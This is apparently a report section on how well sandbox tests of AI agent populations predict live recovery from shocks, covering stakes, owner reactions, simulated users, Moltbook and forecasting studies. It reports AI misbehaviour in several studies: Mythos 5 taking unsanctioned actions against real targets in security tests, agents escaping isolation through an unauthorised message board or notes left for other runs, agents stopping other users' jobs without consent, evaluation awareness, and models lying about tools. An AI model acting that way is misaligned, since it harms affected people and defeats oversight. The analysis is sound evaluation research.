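In 2007, Steven Levitt and John List argued that people behave differently in laboratory experiments than in markets, for reasons that paying them does not remove. Participants know that someone is watching them, they have volunteered, the setting is unfamiliar, and the sums are usually small. List had compared sports-card dealers in an experiment with dealers at a trade show who did not know that anyone was studying them. In the experiment, dealers who received a higher price supplied better cards. At the show, a higher price improved the cards much less when the dealer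 was unlikely to meet the buyer again.

Armin Falk and James Heckman replied that an experiment should be judged by its controlled variation rather than its realism, and that researchers can vary stakes, scrutiny and the choice of participants in the laboratory to see whether they matter. Colin Camerer reviewed studies that closely matched a laboratory task with a field setting. He argued that the laboratory and field results agreed in most of them, and that the card-dealer data were less clear-cut than the critics had suggested. In 1999, Camerer and Robin Hogarth had reviewed 74 experiments and found that higher pay most often left average performance unchanged but made it less variable.

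The replies make a persuasive case for testing the effect of stakes directly in agent populations. Researchers can run the same shock with owners who stand to lose nothing, $10 or $100 and see whether the return time changes. The replies give less reason to expect that the results will hold in live deployment, because a company that is losing thousands of dollars an hour has choices that a paid volunteer lacks, such as shutting its agents down.

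In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents negotiated in four parallel markets in December 2025, but people exchanged the goods from only one, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees could not intervene once trading began, and they learned which market was real only at the end. Their stakes could therefore affect trading only through the instructions they gave beforehand, which applied to all four markets. *Project Deal* shows that agents can trade real goods, but because the owners could not intervene, it does not show how they would react to a shock, which an operator would need to know.

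It also shows that owners may not react even when their agents get them worse deals. In the two markets that mixed models, the agents ran on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all four markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. Yet of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

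### How owners' reactions change the recovery rate

Once owners can react, a recovery rate measured without them may no longer apply. This is an example of the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976. He argued that a measured response depends on people's rules for making decisions, which they change when conditions change. For example, economists had observed that inflation tended to be higher when unemployment was lower, and some governments hoped to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Workers and firms came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices, and the pattern broke down.

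The response slope of an agent population likewise depends on its owners' rules. Suppose a population has a slope of 0.90 when owners do nothing. Now the owners rewrite their agents' prompts every round to push the outcome back towards normal, relying on a report that is one round old. If x is the deviation and k is the fraction of the reported deviation that they try to cancel,

next x = 0.9 × (current x) − k × (previous x).

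The table gives the factor by which the deviation eventually shrinks per round, ignoring its swings from side to side.

| Fraction owners try to cancel (k) | Factor per round | Return time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10 rounds |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 3.4 rounds |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 19 rounds |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | No recovery |

Recovery is five times as fast when owners react mildly. But if they try to cancel the whole reported deviation, which seems the natural response, the population keeps oscillating indefinitely. Owners with more to lose may well react more strongly, so raising the stakes could speed up recovery up to a point, but prevent it beyond that.

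Withdrawing agents can also help or harm. Imagine that 80% of agents produce an average of 1.05 new faulty messages for each one they read, while the other 20% belong to careful owners and produce 0.30. The average is again 0.90. If owners withdraw agents that have picked up a fault soon enough to stop a tenth of the faulty messages from spreading, the slope falls to 0.81 and the return time to about 5 rounds. If instead half of the careful owners get scared and withdraw their agents, the slope among the remaining agents rises to 0.97 and the return time to 30 rounds. If all of the careful owners do so, the population no longer recovers. Switching models changes the mix of agents, which can stabilize or destabilize the population for the reasons given in the previous section.

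A sandbox can include these reactions if researchers write down a rule for each owner, but the Lucas critique applies to those rules too, because an owner who has lost money in one incident will probably act sooner in the next. Researchers should therefore test several rules, including one in which owners react strongly to old information.

### One agent for each user

Owners also influence a population before anything goes wrong, because each gives its agent a different goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several users compete for something scarce, such as a computing budget or clinic appointments. They compared runs in which one agent, the coordinator, acted for everyone with runs in which each user had a separate agent, with or without a way to exchange messages.

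In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs overnight than their shared budget allowed. The table gives the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Model | One coordinator | Separate agents with messages | Separate agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Many of the separate agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. By contrast, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

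Direct messages did not always help. In the clinic scenarios, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81.0% of urgent patients without direct messages and 69.5% with them. The ranking of the two designs reversed between environments, so even a ranking from a sandbox may not hold for a different kind of work.

Paliskara and colleagues closed some of the gaps with changes that an owner or platform might make after a run of failures. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. In another environment, agents arranged group meals and trips, and often placed the order before a relevant message reached them. When the researchers reran failed cases without changes, Opus 5 teams honoured the user's request 45.5% of the time. Making agents read their messages before ordering raised this to 73.1%.

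The users in these scenarios were fictional and nobody lost money, so the gaps came from dividing the work and the goals. The researchers measured how well groups performed rather than how they recovered from a shock. Still, a sandbox whose agents all serve one goal would be a poor model of a marketplace, where perhaps no one is responsible for repairing damage that affects everyone.

### Why recognising a test could matter

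Levitt and List's point about scrutiny also applies to the agents. Models can often tell a test from real use, and some behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A sandbox usually contains more signs of a test than a live deployment does, so agents might check each other's messages more carefully in the sandbox. The population would then recover faster there than in live deployment.

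Needham and colleagues tested recognition in 2025 by showing models transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The models performed well above chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. The same paper cites experiments in which Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened or weakened models' awareness of a test. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

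Both steps have to hold for the sandbox estimate to be wrong. If agents that recognise a test have one average slope and the rest have another,

sandbox slope − live slope = (difference in the share of agents that recognise a test) × (difference in slope between agents that do and agents that don't).

Suppose 60% of agents recognise a test in the sandbox and 10% suspect one in live deployment. Agents that think they are being tested produce 0.70 new faulty messages for each one they read, and the others produce 0.95. The slope is then 0.80 in the sandbox and 0.925 in live deployment, so the sandbox predicts a return time of 5 rounds when the true figure is about 13. If recognition doesn't change behaviour, or if live agents suspect a test just as often, the error is zero. Needham and colleagues' result concerns only the ability to recognise a test, so even a perfect score would not establish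 that the sandbox estimate is wrong.

The direction of the error depends on what the agent concludes. An agent that thinks someone is grading its conduct may take more care than usual, which makes the sandbox population look more resilient than it would be in deployment. If the agent thinks only that its surroundings are simulated, it may take less care, because nobody can be harmed, and the population will look too fragile.

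### Experiments that changed what the model was told

The best evidence on whether an agent's conclusion about being in a test changes its behaviour comes from incidents in 2026 in which models acted against real outside systems during security tests. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, in which Claude models were told they had no internet access but did have it. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite strong signs that they were real. When researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly acknowledged such evidence at only 1% of its steps.

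The researchers then replayed the incident from two points, adding stronger signs that the surroundings were real. At the later point, the model noted that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Stating outright that the system was real stopped the original plan in every replay, although in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

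In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that belief had an even weaker effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 test runs. AISI (2026) reports that the most serious case caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case at AISI, making up to 16 edits to the model's summary of its earlier work to indicate that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked, that going ahead would be harmful and out of bounds, but it went ahead in every replay, even with all 16 edits.

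These replays suggest that the formula's second factor can be close to zero. Learning that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 said in this situation far more than what it did. Adding a direct prohibition to the 16 edits was much more effective, and the model then went ahead in only 3 of 25 replays. Anthropic likewise found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of replays if it was the latest message, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more steps since. If owners try to calm a population with a single corrective message, its effect may therefore wear off quickly.

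These results may not generalize far. Each replay began when the model was already well into its task, and Anthropic suspects that it kept going because of momentum. A model that learned at the start that its surroundings were real might act differently. The experiments also tested single agents on security tasks, where acting against a target is part of the job, and did not measure how agents respond to a faulty message from another agent.

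Results from newer models are harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios with similar temptations. Mythos 5 attempted the most serious harmful action in 60% of runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. But the later models were also much more likely to mention in their reasoning that their conduct might be being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The later models may be safer, or they may be better at recognising such tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the harmful action in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might take the action less often if it believed the setting was real.

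A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show what it has recognised. When Anthropic asked follow-up questions, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time normally and 27% of the time when the question described the answer as private.

### Testing for the effect in a population

Researchers can measure how much recognising a test affects recovery by repeating the same shock in sandboxes with more or fewer signs of being a test. Suppose 60% of agents recognise the test in an obviously artificial sandbox, where the slope is 0.80, and 20% recognise it in a more realistic one, where the slope is 0.90. If the slope changes linearly with recognition, it would be 0.95 with no recognition. If the slope is the same in both sandboxes despite a large difference in recognition, researchers can worry less about this source of error.

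*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that telling models they were in live deployment did not convince them that they were serving real users, because the style of the requests influenced them more. Real messages are a better starting point for a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the institute collected records of its staff's work with Claude Code, a coding agent, so that researchers could separate suspicion of being tested caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment.

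Making a sandbox more realistic cannot remove suspicion caused by the task itself. This is a particular problem for resilience tests, because shocks such as replacing half of a population overnight or feeding it a coordinated falsehood are rare in agents' ordinary work. Small shocks look more natural, so a sandbox may measure how well a population recovers from them more accurately than it measures the largest shock the population can absorb.

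### Agents that were not isolated

All these calculations assume that researchers know which agents can influence each other. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI security evaluation had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a similar case, in which an agent in one run of AISI's test left written instructions for agents in other runs.

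Hidden links of this kind distort a resilience estimate in two ways. If two copies of a population each have a slope of 0.80 on their own, and each picks up 0.10 new faulty messages for every one in the other copy, a shock to both fades with a slope of 0.90. The researchers would then report a return time of 10 rounds for a population that needs 5 on its own. They would also be too confident in that figure, because linked runs are not independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 40 runs contain about as much information as 8 independent ones.

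A simple way to check whether runs are connected is to give each one a harmless, unique code word and search for it in the records of all the others. Agents could still pass on information without using the code word, so researchers should also shock one run and leave the rest alone. If the others change as well, the runs are connected.

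## Human participants

Most sandboxes contain no people, but live deployments usually include them. Customers give agents incomplete instructions, complain about mistakes and sometimes leave, while owners rewrite their agents' prompts. Researchers can leave these people out, have language models play them, or recruit a few real participants, but any of these choices can distort a recovery rate.

### Mixed groups are not an average

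Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, found that a mixed group doesn't behave like a weighted average of an all-human group and an all-agent group, which makes leaving people out of a sandbox matter more. Their 24-member groups mixed people recruited at Chinese universities with agents running on an Alibaba model. In each of 40 rounds, every member met a random partner. Both described the same abstract shape in one sentence, then saw each other's description and a similarity score. People earned more for similar descriptions. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many.

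The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of final descriptions, where 1 means identical.

| Agents in the group | Pairs with one person and one agent | Final consensus | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.695 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 23% | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 46% | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 52% | 0.594 | −14.5% |
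| 18 (75%) | 39% | 0.725 | +4.3% |

Chen and colleagues did not run an all-agent group, but no result from one could put these figures on a straight line. If consensus were a weighted average, the result from the group with eight agents would imply a consensus of 0.21 in an all-agent group, while the result from the group with 18 agents would imply 0.74.

A weighted average fails because it ignores pairs of one person and one agent, which don't exist in all-human or all-agent groups. Suppose the similarity is 0.70 between two people, 0.74 between two agents and 0.35 between a person and an agent. Averaging over all pairs gives a consensus of 0.54 with eight agents, close to the observed figure, but only 0.59 with 18 agents. To reach the observed 0.725, the similarity between people and agents would have to double to about 0.71. So even a measurement of how people and agents interact may not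 hold when the mix changes.

The groups differed in who adapted to whom, which a measure of consensus alone would not show. With three agents, the agents appeared to move further towards the people's initial descriptions than the people moved towards the agents', although three agents are too few to be sure. With eight or more, the people moved further. The agents' descriptions were more alike from the start and changed less from round to round, so people increasingly converged on them. The group with three agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and the group with 18 on words such as "triangle" and "square".

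People in the group with 18 agents also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents. Paid participants usually stay to the end of an experiment, but a live user who dislikes what the population has settled on might leave.

This experiment had no shock, so it shows how a convention forms but doesn't directly test recovery. Chen and colleagues ran only one group for each mix, so part of the pattern may be luck. The dip also depends on the model. With a smaller version of the model, a group with eight agents reached 0.725 instead of 0.534. The percentages at which consensus fell are therefore unlikely to apply elsewhere. A safer conclusion is that tests of pure groups can't predict how a mixed group will behave, just as two models that each recover alone may not recover together.

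### A resilience score for people and agents

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) did apply shocks, and compared groups of people with groups of agents running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The players picked apples from six shared trees. Regrowth depended on how many apples were left on a tree, and a tree disappeared for good when someone took its last one. A bot harvested greedily throughout. One, two or three times per episode, the researchers also removed each apple with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and combining these frequencies and probabilities gave nine scenarios. Some groups could communicate and others could not.

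The researchers tracked the apples left, the trees left, how equally the players shared the harvest and how long players waited between apples. For each indicator, the cooperative resilience score is

ρ = (t₀ + F × t₁ + R × t₂) / (t₀ + t₁ + t₂).

Here t₀ is the time before the shock, t₁ the time from the shock to the worst point, and t₂ the time from the worst point to the end. F (failure) compares the indicator with an undisturbed baseline during t₁, and R (recovery) does the same during t₂. The paper writes F and R as totals over time, but an undisturbed group gets the intended score of 1 only if they are averages.

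The score combines how far a group falls with how well it recovers. Suppose a shock hits after 100 of 250 steps. One group declines for 50 steps, averaging 0.6 of the baseline, then improves over the last 100 steps, averaging 0.9. Its score is (100 + 30 + 90) / 250 = 0.88. Another group drops to 0.8 at once and stays there. It also scores 0.88, although it never recovers. An operator who needs a return time should therefore look at R, or preferably at the whole curve.

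The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four indicators' scores, so a single low score pulls it down sharply. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a harmonic mean of 0.60 but an arithmetic mean of 0.75.

Human groups scored higher than GPT-4 groups at every level of disruption. Communication helped people only slightly and agents much more, though the agents' scores still fell steeply when shocks were both frequent and severe. In a version four times as long, with slower regrowth, people who could talk scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios. The researchers did not test agents in that version because the GPT-4 groups had used up all the apples within 250 steps.

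Some of this gap may reflect how the groups perform without a shock. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared every group with the same baseline, the median across the four types of group. Suppose people normally leave 20% more apples than this baseline and agents leave 20% fewer. If a shock removes a quarter of each group's apples, people fall to 0.90 of the baseline and agents to 0.60, even though both lost the same proportion.

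The interfaces also differed, since people saw the game, used a keyboard and spoke to each other, while GPT-4 read text summaries of its surroundings and wrote short messages. Every group played the scenarios from mildest to most severe, so practice may have hidden some of the harm from harsher shocks. The groups were small, and the researchers leave larger populations and mixed groups to future work. Current models might do much better than GPT-4. The study is more useful as a method for comparing groups than as evidence that people are generally more resilient than agents.

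### Simulated users make the task easier

Many tests of customer-service agents rely on simulated users because they are cheap and don't tire. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both groups played customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and at a higher rate with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

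The simulators put more details in each message and complained less than people did. One of them, GPT-4o, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to blame the agent, while simulators tended to try another approach politely. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that in planning tasks such as organising a trip, people more often built up a plan step by step, whereas simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start. A person who works in steps may have more chances to notice an error before the agent builds on it.

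Simulated users also rate agents more generously than people do. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall quality higher by 18%, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, was also a poor substitute for people's judgement, since people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed it.

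Simulated users may understate an agent's success on hard tasks and overstate it on easier ones. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted 18 retail tasks by how often an agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. On tasks where it never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it succeeded in three of five runs, the rate with people was only 39.0%. The first result is partly an effect of the sorting. An agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the tasks it never completed in simulation were probably difficult rather than impossible. The second result is harder to explain this way.

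Shocks make tasks harder, so if the direction really does change, the simulator might overstate performance before a shock and understate it afterwards. The population's performance would then appear to fall further than it would with people.

### How over-cooperative users bias a recovery rate

Simulated users can make a population of agents seem to recover faster than it would with real users if their requests are clear and complete, because such requests cause fewer new errors. They can also make recovery seem too slow if they rarely object, since more errors then go uncorrected.

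Let r be the average number of new faulty messages that each faulty message would cause if users corrected nothing, and let c be the fraction of those that users catch before they spread. The response slope is then

s = r × (1 − c).

The numbers in the table are invented, on the assumption that clearer requests lower r from 1.10 to 0.95 and that politeness lowers c from 0.20 to 0.05.

| Users | r | c | Response slope | Return time |
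|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 8.3 rounds |
| Simulated, with clearer requests only | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 4.2 rounds |
| Simulated, with fewer corrections only | 1.10 | 0.05 | 1.05 | No recovery |
| Simulated, with both differences | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 10.3 rounds |

When both differences are present, the sandbox slightly understates resilience. The two errors cancel if clearer requests reduce r by about 16%. If clearer requests reduce r by more than that, the sandbox overstates resilience.

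Zhou, Sun and colleagues found both differences in their tests, and the agent usually did better with simulated users. This suggests that a sandbox with simulated users will tend to overestimate ordinary performance. It is weaker evidence about recovery, because corrections matter more when there are many errors to correct. The bias probably also varies between designs. A design that depends on users to report mistakes would look worse in the sandbox than it is, and one that handles vague requests badly would look better. Simulated users could therefore reverse the ranking of two designs.

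Overly positive feedback can also make the population seem to recover too early, if researchers judge recovery by simulated users' ratings. Suppose the true slope is 0.90 and a shock lowers quality by 20 points. Quality returns to within 5 points of normal after 14 rounds, but if the ratings show only half of each round's shortfall from normal, it appears to do so after 7. Researchers can avoid this error by estimating the slope from the ratio of one round's shortfall to the previous round's, since halving both leaves the ratio unchanged.

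Simulators are hard to fix. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues prompted one to behave more like the people they had observed, some features improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Switching simulators does not reliably help either. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the user, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, the agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%.

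### How many people a sandbox needs

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. If the ranking of agents stays the same, the simulated results are more credible. To measure resilience, some of these tasks should take place during a shock.

A small sample may be enough to check a ranking but not to estimate a return time. Suppose r is known to be 1.10 and researchers show people 100 faulty messages to estimate c. If people catch 20 of them, the 95% range for the slope is 0.79 to 0.97, and the return time could be from 5 to 30 rounds. With 1,600 messages, the return time range narrows to 7 to 10 rounds. This calculation treats every message as independent, so 16 people who each read 100 messages would provide less information than 1,600 people who each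 read one.

Results also depend on which people take part. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the difference was nearly 19 percentage points. The simulated users also matched the Black speakers less closely. The researchers found no significant differences between participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria. A sandbox tested only with white speakers of Standard American English could overstate how well the live agents serve everyone else.

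Sampling individuals also can't capture how people react to one another. If customers leave because they see others leaving, researchers have to observe whole groups, which takes many more people. Chen and colleagues needed 127 people to fill eight groups, three of them for follow-up experiments.

### How far people drove behaviour on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, it can be hard to tell whether people are involved at all. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats it as a society in which no human users take part in the interactions. But people write the files that configure the agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that these files shape what agents discuss and how they communicate, though some owners leave their agents more freedom than others. It also describes people who got around the platform's checks to run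 large spam campaigns.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to measure people's influence on Moltbook agents. The agents normally wake on a schedule, such as every four hours, so Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Li classed accounts with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% human-influenced and the rest unclear. None of the six viral topics Li traced, which included claims of consciousness and a new religion, began with a clearly autonomous account.

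The 54.8% figure is better read as the share of accounts with irregular timing. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting indicates automation, but points out that an agent may post irregularly because someone mentions it or because its owner's laptop shuts down. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that private instructions could produce any post an agent might write unprompted, so observers can't attribute any individual post with certainty. Li's other indicators, based on post content and the owners' accounts, weren't significantly associated with timing, so they don't corroborate the classification.

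Li relies mainly on an outage that began on January 31, after researchers discovered a security flaw. When the site returned on February 3, owners had to reconnect their agents. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. But Li also states that scheduled agents resumed before people re-engaged, which contradicts this finding. The order in which accounts returned may mainly reflect which owners were paying attention.

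People can also influence agents without prompting each post. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners, using the owners' posts on Twitter/X. Agents were more like their own owners than like randomly chosen users in topics, values, emotional tone and style. This was true even of agents whose owners had not written a public description for them. A sandbox of agents with generic prompts would lack the variety that owners bring to a live deployment, even when those owners never intervene after launch.

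Platform rules, as well as owners, influenced agents on Moltbook. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that strict rules changed agents' behaviour overnight, while softer guidance had little effect. Li recounts the security firm Wiz's finding that about 17,000 people controlled a claimed 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 each. One owner's mistake could therefore affect many agents at once, which a sandbox would miss if it made agents fail independently.

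### People who repair faults and people who exploit them

The best evidence that people repair faults in a live agent population comes from Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*. They analysed 13.5 million Moltbook posts and comments and found that agents became more repetitive over several weeks. They also interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. One owner noticed that his agent was "always responding to the same stuff" and broadened its subject from food prices to finance. About 94% of the surveyed owners had changed their agent's setup.

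However, owners who noticed a problem did not always fix it. Owners of repetitive agents also noticed the repetition, but cared less about it. Owners of more varied agents were more likely to value originality, but did not intervene significantly more often. The survey covered only owners of relatively distinctive agents, and 18.6% of those invited gave usable answers. The population as a whole kept narrowing despite owners' changes, but because owners chose whether to intervene, the study can't show how much those changes helped.

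The outage offers a rough view of how people respond to a large shock. Li found that promotional content rose from 20.1% before the outage to 28.0% after it, while casual social posts fell by 59.8%. Two days after the restart, four accounts flooded the site with about 118,000 comments in one day, so measuring recovery by comment counts would have made the population look healthy. Many people also lost interest. Of 629 accounts that Li initially classified as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the later part of the study, though the outage may not be the reason. These data are evidence that people exploited a disrupted system and abandoned their agents, but not that they panicked.

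Whether people speed up recovery can depend on the size of the shock, because their attention is limited. Suppose, as before, that each faulty message would cause 1.10 new ones and that people catch 20% of those, but no more than 20 per round. After a small shock, the slope is 0.88 and the population recovers. Above 200 faulty messages, the number would rise by more than 20 in the next round if nobody caught any, so it keeps growing even when people catch all they can. A sandbox test with 50 faulty messages would give a return time of about 8 rounds and would not reveal this limit. Even a test with 500 would miss it if the simulated user checked every message.

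If half of the people leave, the rest can catch only 10 messages per round, and the threshold falls from 200 to 100. If exploiters then add 6 new faulty messages every round, the population has no stable level, so faults accumulate even without another shock. Panic could have a similar effect if people stopped checking or all intervened at once using old information.

Researchers can test whether recovery depends on human correction by running the same shock with the normal amount of correction, half as much, and none. If the population recovers without correction, people's limited attention is less of a concern, although exploiters could still overwhelm the population. If it recovers only with correction, the sandbox estimate is valid only while enough people stay and keep checking.

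## Predictions compared with live results

Differences in size, models, stakes and people can all make a sandbox misleading, but only a comparison with live results shows how large the errors are. Researchers have published a few such comparisons for systems built on language models. None measures recovery from a shock, so they are only indirect evidence about resilience.

### Forecasting a new model's misbehaviour

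*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison, a test of a method called deployment simulation. The researchers take real conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about using a tool. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

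The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers filed forecasts before the release, then revised them afterwards because they had improved the simulator. They had not yet looked at the live results when they revised the forecasts, so the revised versions were blind even though they were made after the release.

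Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a log scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the rate is high or low. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The table gives five of the GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
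|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4.

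The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because some misbehaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and a method can achieve a high correlation just by telling common ones from rare ones. For the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

In their planned statistical test, Williams and colleagues likewise found no evidence that the simulation predicted better overall than this "no change" forecast. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. This result depended largely on a few common behaviours. Excluding fabricated facts would have given the simulation the better average, while excluding lying about tools would have put it further behind.

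The simulation was more useful for behaviours whose live rate changed substantially. It beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change this much.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a traditional OpenAI test made up of requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the rate of a behaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six errors made with Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, which no version produced in that test, so it predicted no change each time. Without those three cases, the simulation was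 right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

The study most strongly supports predicting the direction of change, which amounts to ranking two versions of a model. Its support for predicting whether a behaviour will exceed a threshold depends on the threshold chosen. At 30 cases per 100,000 replies, the forecasts would have identified six of the ten behaviours that exceeded the threshold. At 50, they would have identified five of six. The study supports predictions of actual rates only within a wide margin.

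### Why some forecasts were far off

Once GPT-5.4 was live, the researchers could divide each error into two parts. They had the model regenerate replies to its own live conversations, which gave a simulated rate without any difference in traffic. Then

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / simulated rate on new traffic) × (simulated rate on new traffic / actual rate).

The first factor is the effect of traffic shift, meaning people talked to GPT-5.4 about different things than they had to GPT-5.2. The second is environment mismatch, meaning the model behaved differently in the simulator than in ChatGPT even in the same conversations. The factors can cancel. If traffic shift halves a forecast and environment mismatch doubles it, the forecast is exactly right despite both errors.

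Environment mismatch was the main source of the largest errors. According to Williams and colleagues, the largest error without it would have been a factor of about 2.5, so it must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. They suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live system, and they have since fixed that software. This is encouraging, because a developer can correct its own software more easily than foresee what users will ask. But the researchers have not yet shown that the fix makes forecasts for the next release more accurate.

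The live rate also changed over time. For a typical behaviour, it varied more within a release than between one release and the next, although the opposite held for the behaviours that varied most. OpenAI adjusted its system prompts and other settings during each release, which may explain part of this variation. A forecast for a model's first month could therefore be wrong for its third. A live recovery rate may drift in the same way, so anyone checking a sandbox estimate should specify the period it covers.

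Evaluation awareness is a less likely explanation for the errors. When separate copies of GPT-5.2 read finished transcripts and judged whether each came from a test, they flagged 99 to 100% of those from traditional tests and about 5% of live conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the live rate. These rates measure how recognisable a test is from its transcript, not how often the model noticed one while replying.

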